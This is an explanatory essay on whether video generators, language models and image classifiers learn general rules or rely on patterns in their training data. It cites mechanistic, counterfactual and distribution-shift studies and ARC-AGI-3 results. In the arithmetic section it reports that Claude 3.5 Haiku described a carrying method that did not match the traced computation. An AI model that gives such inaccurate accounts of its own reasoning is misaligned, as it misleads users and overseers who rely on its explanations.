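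Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) corrected 57.6 per cent of the benchmark's samples in *Physics-IQ Verified*. Some prompts were vague or wrong about what happens, and some recordings contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They scored six generators on both versions, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.46, which means that about a quarter of the pairs of generators swapped order. Small differences on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one generator has learned more physics than another.

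A video generator can also get the motion right because the prompt describes it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* notes that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the text mentioned that it falls. Li, Wu and colleagues measured this effect. When the prompt said that a ball ends up in a tray, it did so in 98 to 100 per cent of videos from six of seven generators. With a neutral prompt, the share fell by 33 to 96 percentage points.

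*Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) reports that most generators make objects fall about as slowly as on the Moon or Mars, and that a small add-on trained on 100 examples brings the motion closer to Earth's. But Li, Wu and colleagues found that generators stretch an event to fit the length of the video. Gravity seemed 5.6 to 7.3 times stronger in three-second clips than in eight-second ones. If an event always takes the same fraction of the clip, the expected ratio is (8/3)², or 7.1, because the distance an object falls is proportional to the square of the time.

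Interactive world simulators generate video in response to a user's actions, so they could in principle show whether a system predicts the effects of interventions. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) ranks Genie 3, Google DeepMind's simulator, first for physics in first-person scenes but eighth on the benchmark's action score. Such rankings don't show whether a system's training videos contained similar motion. *WMEval* (2026), which compares interactive world simulators with physical simulations, reports that earlier benchmarks did not standardise the inputs or the method of interaction.

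### Whether broad training leaves anything out of range

One can object that Kang and colleagues created the problem by training on such a narrow range. A generator trained on a large share of the world's video has been trained on examples of balls moving at every ordinary speed. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says such systems implicitly learn physical principles from massive datasets, citing a video by Google's Veo 3 in which a basketball bounces convincingly down a flight of stairs. The collision experiment gives this objection some support, because the models did well on speeds missing from the training data when it included examples all around those speeds. If the training data surrounds nearly every case that comes up in use in the same way, imitation may be good enough.

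A training set can include every value of every property of a scene and still miss most of the combinations. Ten properties with ten possible values each, such as the object's size, its speed and the camera angle, give ten billion combinations. The barrier experiment is also hard to reconcile with the objection. Either a ball rolling towards a hump is within the range of ordinary video, and broad training has not produced reliable physics even there, or it is outside that range, and such cases are not rare. The same patterns appeared when the first frame was a photograph of a real track, so the artificial drawings did not cause them.

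A fair test would need a broad training set with known contents. Researchers could remove every clip of, say, a ball rolling at medium speed and train one generator on the rest. They would train a second generator on an equally large set that includes such clips. Both would receive a neutral prompt, a fixed clip length and several opening frames, because a single frame does not show speed. The test videos could follow *LikePhys* (2025), which uses simulated pairs that have the same objects, lighting and camera and differ only in whether they obey physical law.

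The direction of the errors would matter as much as their size. If the first generator shifted medium speeds towards the slower and faster ones it had seen, it would be imitating examples, as the small models did. If it handled medium speeds as well as the second generator, the objection would be right about that range at least. Training a large generator twice would be expensive. Further training an existing one on simulated videos, as with Open-Sora, is much cheaper, but we wouldn't know what the generator had already seen.

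## Large language models on arithmetic, altered problems and unfamiliar games

Large language models raise the same difficulty as broadly trained video generators, because almost any ordinary question may have appeared in their training text. A model that answers 36 + 59 correctly could have stored the sum, combined several rules of thumb or learned to add. Researchers have tried to find out which by tracing the calculation inside the network, altering familiar problems, and building games that should be new to every model.

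### How models add two numbers

Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Given "36 + 59 =", it therefore has to produce the whole answer in one pass through its layers, without writing out intermediate steps. It has ample room for a lookup table of answers. The 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100 take up about 76,000 bits, and a model of this size could hold roughly 29 billion bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured.

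Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of four language models that do arithmetic. They ran a model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, while replacing the activity of a single component with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that component mattered. Most of the computation took place in neurons in the middle and later layers, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to get the answers right.

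One of these neurons fires on subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Several neurons together can pick out the answer, though no single one does. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 165. The only number whose score all three raise is 158.

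Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons into types like these. Switching off every neuron of one type cut accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", a phrase sceptics also use for language models in general. In saved copies of one model from different stages of training, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign of the switch from one mechanism to another that Nanda and colleagues saw in modular addition.

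In 2025, another team traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and found two calculations running side by side. One roughly estimates the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit calculation is a small lookup table, because 100 pairs of digits are enough to give the last digit of all 10,000 sums. The model also uses this table in contexts very different from ordinary arithmetic problems. In a journal reference, the entry for 6 and 9 helped it predict that volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of carrying the one,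 which did not match the trace.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to a general rule. They studied three models and found that each number's position in the network's activations follows a helix. It has a straight part, which grows with the number, and circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. They argue that the models add by combining angles, as the small networks do in modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

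| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | ends in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | last two digits are 95 |

Using several circles again makes the answer more reliable than using one, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle but 36° apart on the circle of ten. The straight part distinguishes 95 from 195.

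Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing a number's activations with the nearest point on the fitted helix. The model recovered the right answer almost as well as with the original activations. Removing the helix damaged addition about as much as removing the activations altogether.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

The helix and the bag of heuristics may describe the same calculation. A neuron that responds to one direction on the circle of ten fires for numbers with a particular last digit. A neuron that does so on the circle of a hundred fires for a range of numbers, and one that does so on the circle of two fires for even or odd numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found these same patterns, and both teams' studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

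The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit this picture. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar split, in which slowly repeating features give the approximate size of the answer and quickly repeating ones give facts such as whether it is even. Another team found that Llama 3 8B's wrong answers tend to have most of their digits right, even when the answers are far from the true value. This would make sense if the model computes the digits partly independently.

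The disagreement is about how a model combines the two numbers. Combining angles is a single operation that works for every pair, while the last-digit table in Haiku has separate entries for different pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which their models combine the angles, and they accept that this may be only one of several methods the models use. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B than for the other two models. Haiku is not one of those three models, so it may add in a different way.

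None of these models adds as reliably as a correct rule would. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's test on all 10,000 sums, Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 and Pythia-6.9B 77.2, and all three did worse on larger numbers. The bag of heuristics also fails on some problems. Nikankin and colleagues found that there were enough relevant neurons for these problems, but they gave the right answer slightly too little support.

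### Changing one condition of a familiar problem

The last-digit table and the circles of ten and a hundred are specific to base 10. The school method of addition is more general, because it works in another base if you change the number at which you carry. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and you carry at nine. To add 27 and 62, you add 7 and 2 to get nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then you add 2, 6 and the carried 1 to get nine again, so the answer is 100. A base-10 mechanism gives 89, which contains a digit that base 9 doesn't have.

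*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on eleven tasks with altered conditions. Three of the tasks were adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, reading a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Each task kept its usual method of solution, and the models were told the new condition in the prompt.

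A model could fail such a test by ignoring the new condition, so each test came with a simpler question to check for this. For base 9, the model had to give the number that follows another, such as 10 after 8. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still scored much lower on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from near-perfect to near-zero. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

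In arithmetic, the models' accuracy depended more on how common a base is than on how close it is to base 10. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Similarly, swapping north and south usually reduced accuracy less than other changes of direction, perhaps because the vertical axis points down in some plotting software. A general method of addition or navigation would not depend on how common a convention is.

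Wu and colleagues still found signs that models use a shared method for the ordinary and altered versions of a task. Models scored above chance on most altered tasks, and those that did well on the ordinary version usually did well on the altered one. They conclude that reasoning and recitation lie on a continuum. They also concede that some altered tasks may be inherently harder, and that people with little time might do worse on them too.

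### Likely answers and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the fact that language models learn by predicting text to predict where they would fail. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, though neither is harder to undo. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not having been planned from the beginning, but with a shift of 12 it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

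GPT-4 showed the same contrast in a calculation. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. McCoy and colleagues also varied the text a model had to read or produce while keeping the task the same.

| Task for GPT-4 | Easier case | Accuracy | Harder case | Accuracy |
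|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | likely sentence as answer | 51% | unlikely answer | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | likely sentence as answer | 97% | unlikely answer | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | common version | 42% | rare version | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | likely sentence as input | 21% | unlikely input | 11% |

These errors make sense for a text predictor. When either of two letters could come next, it should favour the one that makes the sentence more likely, which is the right way to read a misprint or a damaged scan. But a cipher has only one correct decoding, however unlikely the sentence. A system that decoded each letter with certainty would do equally well on likely and unlikely sentences, so the gap between 51 and 13 per cent suggests that GPT-4 relied partly on how likely the sentence was.

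A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had trained this model to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, using *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model according to whether its answers succeed. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 did about as well on the rare version as on the common one. For example, it scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters.

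Some of the old bias remained. On a sorting task made harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely answers to 47 per cent for the least likely. It also tended to write more reasoning before giving an unlikely answer.

GPT-4's failures on rare tasks were largely gone in a model trained differently, though probably still partly on next-word prediction. Those failures were therefore not a permanent limit of language models.

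### Puzzles with short rules and long solutions

Writing out intermediate steps should help a model apply a short rule many times, as it did for the cellular-automaton network that could write out each state. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested this on puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. It compared reasoning models with standard ones from the same developers, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero.

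One of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short method solves it completely. To move N discs, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, then moves the others on top of it. A model that had learned this method should be able to apply it to any number of discs, so a collapse to zero accuracy looks like evidence that the model had learned something else.

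A model's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse as discs are added, even if the model follows the right method, because the shortest solution with N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. If the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake on each move, and any mistake ruined the attempt, it would solve 77 per cent of puzzles with 8 discs, 36 per cent with 10, and fewer than 2 per cent with 12.

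*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a rebuttal that one author credits mostly to the model Claude Opus, argues that the models ran into limits on the length of their answers, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. It recommends allowing answers in other forms, which could distinguish knowing a method from carrying it out in full.

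A short program that prints the moves would be one such form. It would avoid the length limit, but programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online, so a model might reproduce one. A model also may not use a rule that appears in its training text, just as some language models did not apply the inverse-square law to unlabelled orbits. A stronger test would change the puzzle's rules so that no published program solves it, and keep the solutions short.

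### Games without instructions

Another way to stop models from relying on recall is to write entirely new problems. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of video games for this purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player had to work out earlier.

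The designers used compression to check that the games differed enough from one another. They wrote a program to solve each of two games, then looked for a single program that solved both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than the two combined. If they found one, the games were probably too similar. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more often than once in 10,000 attempts.

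Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed it. So the Foundation's claim that humans can solve every game does not mean that every person can. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

The scoring depends on how many actions a player uses. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the model takes a actions, the score for that level is:

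score = (h / a)²

with h / a capped at 1.15. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1 per cent. To save money, the Foundation stops a run at five times the human number, so a model that completed every level just before that point would score only 4 per cent. Low scores therefore combine failure with slow success.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch in March 2026, at 0.50 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard *harness*, the program that connects a model to the game. The model scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

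| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | private | standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | private | standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | private | standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | private | OpenAI's memory | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | OpenAI's memory | 38.3% |

Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, a very large rise from the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's previous model. News reports often compared that 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses.

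### How close training came to the test

A table of stored solutions can't explain Astra's score unless the private games leaked. The Foundation runs the games used for these scores through the companies' own systems and accepts the small risk of a leak this creates. It keeps a second private set for its competition.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a subtler way to prepare a model for a test. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, most test puzzles will be close to something in the training set. The Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on one of them, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the test's colour codes,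 but the prompt contained only the numbers and did not name the test.

The Foundation published 25 of the new games and kept 110 private, and the private games have mostly different mechanics. Success on one game didn't necessarily carry over to another. When Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, its score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. An entrant in the 2026 competition told ARC Prize that results on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly.

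Training on thousands of generated games might carry over to new games better than a hand-built harness does, and ARC Prize does not report whether Astra had such training. If it did, Astra would not necessarily be a lookup table, since Raventós and colleagues' networks changed from recalling problems to solving new ones once they had trained on enough different problems. But Astra's result would then be closer to in-distribution success on a familiar type of game than to success in an unfamiliar world.

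### What Astra learned during the games

The difference between the two harnesses is evidence that much of Astra's knowledge of each game came from playing it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the difference for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, in long games, dropped the oldest moves, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from the remaining moves and its brief notes. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised the history when it became too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens.

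A model with the solutions stored in its parameters would have little need for this record. Astra improved from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, so it didn't need to reason at length before each move, at least when it had a good memory of the game.

It also needed few moves to learn the rules. With OpenAI's memory method and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. A brute-force search carried out by playing the game would have used far more actions, so any extensive search must have taken place in the model's own calculations, which requires predicting what an action will do before trying it. This is good evidence that Astra had a usable model of the games' dynamics, whether it worked that model out from scratch or adapted it from similar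 games.

Researchers can read some of those dynamics in Astra's notes and programs. ARC Prize found that Astra used its notes to record the positions of objects, the rules and its planned moves in a compact notation of its own. In a separate trial where it could write and run programs, Astra wrote one to navigate a maze with guards, then added others for combat and the guards' movements. Another program compared predictions with what happened in the game. The world model in that trial was partly software that Astra had written during the game, so researchers would not have found all of it by probing the network's parameters.

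It is much harder to say which part of training made this possible. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, language models that answer without a reasoning stage still did poorly even on the Foundation's first test, from 2019. Successful entries in the Foundation's competitions added something to prediction. The 2020 winners searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. In 2024, the best result was 53.5 per cent, and the breakthrough was to train the network further on each new puzzle during the test.

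Reinforcement learning also changes what a model has to learn. A model can often predict the next word well without being able to predict the results of a different action, but it needs that ability to win an unfamiliar game reliably. Astra's score is therefore weak evidence that prediction alone produces world models, even if later training built on what the model learned from prediction. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to test versions of the same model with and without reinforcement learning, and with and without practice on similar games.

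ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed goals and no randomness. Because the same action in the same state always has the same result, a player can reliably test a guess about a rule with a single move. Most situations that people describe in text lack this consistency.

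## Image classifiers on photographs unlike those in training

Researchers have measured distribution shift most thoroughly on image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "cow" or "pneumonia" to a picture. These studies measure how accuracy changes when the pictures change. They can't compare a network's method with a known one, as the Othello studies could, because nobody can write down the true rule for recognising a cow. Most of the scores date from 2018 to 2021, and newer networks score higher, but the relations between the scores are still informative.

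### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They used 3,807 X-rays from Indiana only for testing. Their main measure, the AUC, is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

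The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH, so a classifier could score well by recognising the hospital without looking at the lungs. About 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80 per cent of those without it came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

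A network trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from was right on more than 99.9 per cent of those from the NIH and more than 99.9 per cent of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify it with at least 95 per cent certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell the emergency department from the inpatient wards every time. The emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates.

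To test whether networks exploit such differences, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
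| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's source hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

In the main experiment, the AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815, but the 0.931 was high because the test mixed X-rays from the two training hospitals. On each hospital's X-rays separately, the same network had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it was about as good at detecting pneumonia in Indiana as at the training hospitals. The experiment with altered rates suggests that the shortcut also did some harm, since performance in Indiana got worse when the shortcut was more useful.

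Preferring models that compress the data more would not have prevented this. At the rates above, knowing the hospital saves about 0.15 bits per X-ray, or about 24,000 bits over all the X-rays from the two hospitals. If a rule for recognising the hospital takes fewer bits than that, the shortest description of these data includes the rule.

### Where shortcuts come from

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a general account of such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Of the rules a network could learn, some fit the training set, some of those also pass a held-out test, and only some of these still work when conditions change. They call a rule a shortcut if it passes the held-out test but fails when conditions change.

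The simplest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: judge by shape, judge by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A standard network learned position, so it did no better than guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

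Real photographs also offer many shortcuts. Networks fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this partly to the task, because a classifier needs only some feature that separates the classes and does not have to learn how an animal's parts fit together. Training a network to produce whole pictures does not necessarily prevent such errors, since the small video generators were trained that way and still turned blue balls into blue squares.

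More photographs from the same source don't remove these shortcuts, because cows usually do stand on grass. Networks can pick up such features even when the intended one is easy to learn. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show this mathematically for simple linear classifiers and trace it to geometric and statistical skews that the correlation creates in the data.

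### Identical training, different networks

A network that uses the hospital gets a better held-out score than one that uses only the lungs. In other tasks, several rules score equally well, as the two leap-year rules do before 2100. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls training *underspecified* when it could return many predictors with about the same held-out score. The paper argues that arbitrary details can then affect which one it returns.

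To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger collection. They tested every copy on corrupted versions of the ImageNet test pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy for each group, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

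| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures was almost no help in predicting its score on corrupted ones. For the classes that appear in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, two copies gave different answers on 24.5 per cent of the ImageNet photographs and 50.9 per cent of the unfamiliar ObjectNet ones.

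However, the seed explains only a small part of the failure. On pixelated pictures, each of the 50 copies lost far more accuracy than the gap between the best copy and the worst, so most of the loss comes from something they share. BiT lost much less accuracy on average, but its copies still differed widely when the contrast changed.

D'Amour and colleagues compared ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, which again differed only in their random starting values for fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from training than on pictures from the four familiar types. Two of the networks gave equally reliable probabilities with each familiar type, but with the fifth, one network's probabilities were less reliable than the other's. A clinic that tested the two only with familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

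### A second ImageNet test set

Networks can lose accuracy even on new photographs that researchers have tried to match to the original test set. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They took pictures from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time, and paid online workers to check them under the same instructions. On the 10,000 new pictures, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5 to 44.0.

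One suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the old test. If so, the newest networks should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. They actually gained slightly more:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues think their pictures were a little harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the networks scored almost as well as they had originally. So a small difference in how people select pictures can lower a network's accuracy by about as much as the field had raised it in five years.

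### Accuracy on the line

The formula can't hold for the highest scores, since it predicts that a network with a perfect score on the old test would get only 90.8 per cent on the new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that when plotted on a different scale, the relation is straighter and appears in many other distribution shifts.

They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data from the training source and from a shifted source. A graph plots each model's in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and its out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical axis. Both axes use the *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84.1 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. A perfect score is infinitely far along the scale, so a line through the points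 has no upper limit.

| Training pictures | Shift | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | re-collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | re-collected test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained networks | new cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | new cameras | 0.536 |

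When researchers varied the size of the network, the length of training or the amount of data from the same source, models stayed on the same line relating accuracy on familiar pictures to accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Models that predicted better on familiar pictures therefore usually predicted better on unfamiliar ones too, as one would expect from the compression argument. But most of the lines lie below equal accuracy, so even the better models were less accurate on the unfamiliar pictures.

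The line also gives little information about how a model predicts. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers lie on the same line as deep networks. These classifiers store all the training pictures and label a new one by the stored pictures most similar to it. This is close to a lookup table, but someone who saw only the graph could not tell such a classifier from a weak neural network.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model that produces a line. Suppose each picture is a list x of d numbers. The lists for one class are centred on μ and those for the other on −μ, with random variation of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier has a list of weights θ, which we can scale to length 1, and it chooses the class by the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Now let the shift multiply the centres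 by α and the random variation by γ, and push the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. Then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any classifier chosen beforehand, so the last term is nearly zero. All the linear classifiers then lie close to one line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, an accuracy of 97.7 per cent falls to 91.9 per cent, and an accuracy of 84.1 per cent falls to 75.8 per cent.

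This result depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifier learned. Moving the pneumonia detector to Indiana breaks that condition because it changes the feature the network relied on.

The line is compatible with underspecification, even though the ordinary scores of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did not predict their scores on corrupted pictures. The copies had nearly identical ordinary scores, so a line would predict almost no difference between them. A graph that runs from very weak networks to very strong ones can show a clear line even if scores scatter a few points around it.

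### Robustness above the line

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses such a line as a baseline. Any improvement in ordinary accuracy tends to raise accuracy after the shift as well, so a method for making networks robust should do more than that. The *effective robustness* of a network f is its height above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy of f after the shift − β(accuracy of f before the shift)

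β is the accuracy that the line predicts. Recht and colleagues' formula predicts that a network scoring 75 per cent on the old ImageNet test will score about 63 per cent on the new one. If it scores 67 per cent, its effective robustness is about 4 points. A network can rise above the line by getting worse on the original test, so the study separately measures whether a method raises accuracy after the shift. Few of its 204 networks both rose above the line and gained accuracy after the shift, and none did both by a large margin.

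Part of the gap may arise because the re-collected pictures are harder for networks, though people do about equally well on the original and re-collected pictures. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-10 without training them on any CIFAR-10 pictures. Nothing in their training should have made them more accurate on the original test set than on a re-collected one, yet they still did worse on the re-collected one. But their accuracy fell less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10, so some of the usual drop does seem to come from fitting the training source too closely.

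### Where the line breaks

The satellite and wildlife pictures belong to WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets in which the shift comes from practical use, such as a new camera or a later year. In another of its datasets, Camelyon17, the network classifies tissue samples from breast cancer patients by whether they contain a tumour. The test samples come from a hospital not in the training data, where staff stain and photograph tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found no clear line relating accuracy at the familiar hospitals to accuracy at the new one. Among networks that were right 95 per cent of the time at familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent.

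Neither averaging each type of network over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed this variation. Training on heavily altered copies of the pictures reduced it considerably. Some networks may have relied on staining or lighting, and the alterations may have made those clues less reliable, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

The linear trend can also fail for a simpler reason. When Miller and colleagues added random noise independently to each pixel of CIFAR-10 pictures, the R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. This agrees with their mathematical model, in which the trend is linear only if the variation in the data keeps the same shape after the shift.

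Later work found that the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can be curved or even reversed. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reported that when the data contain a shortcut, plotting one accuracy against the other gives a crescent. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reported cases in which networks that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. In those cases, the network with the best held-out score on familiar data would be a poor choice for the new conditions.

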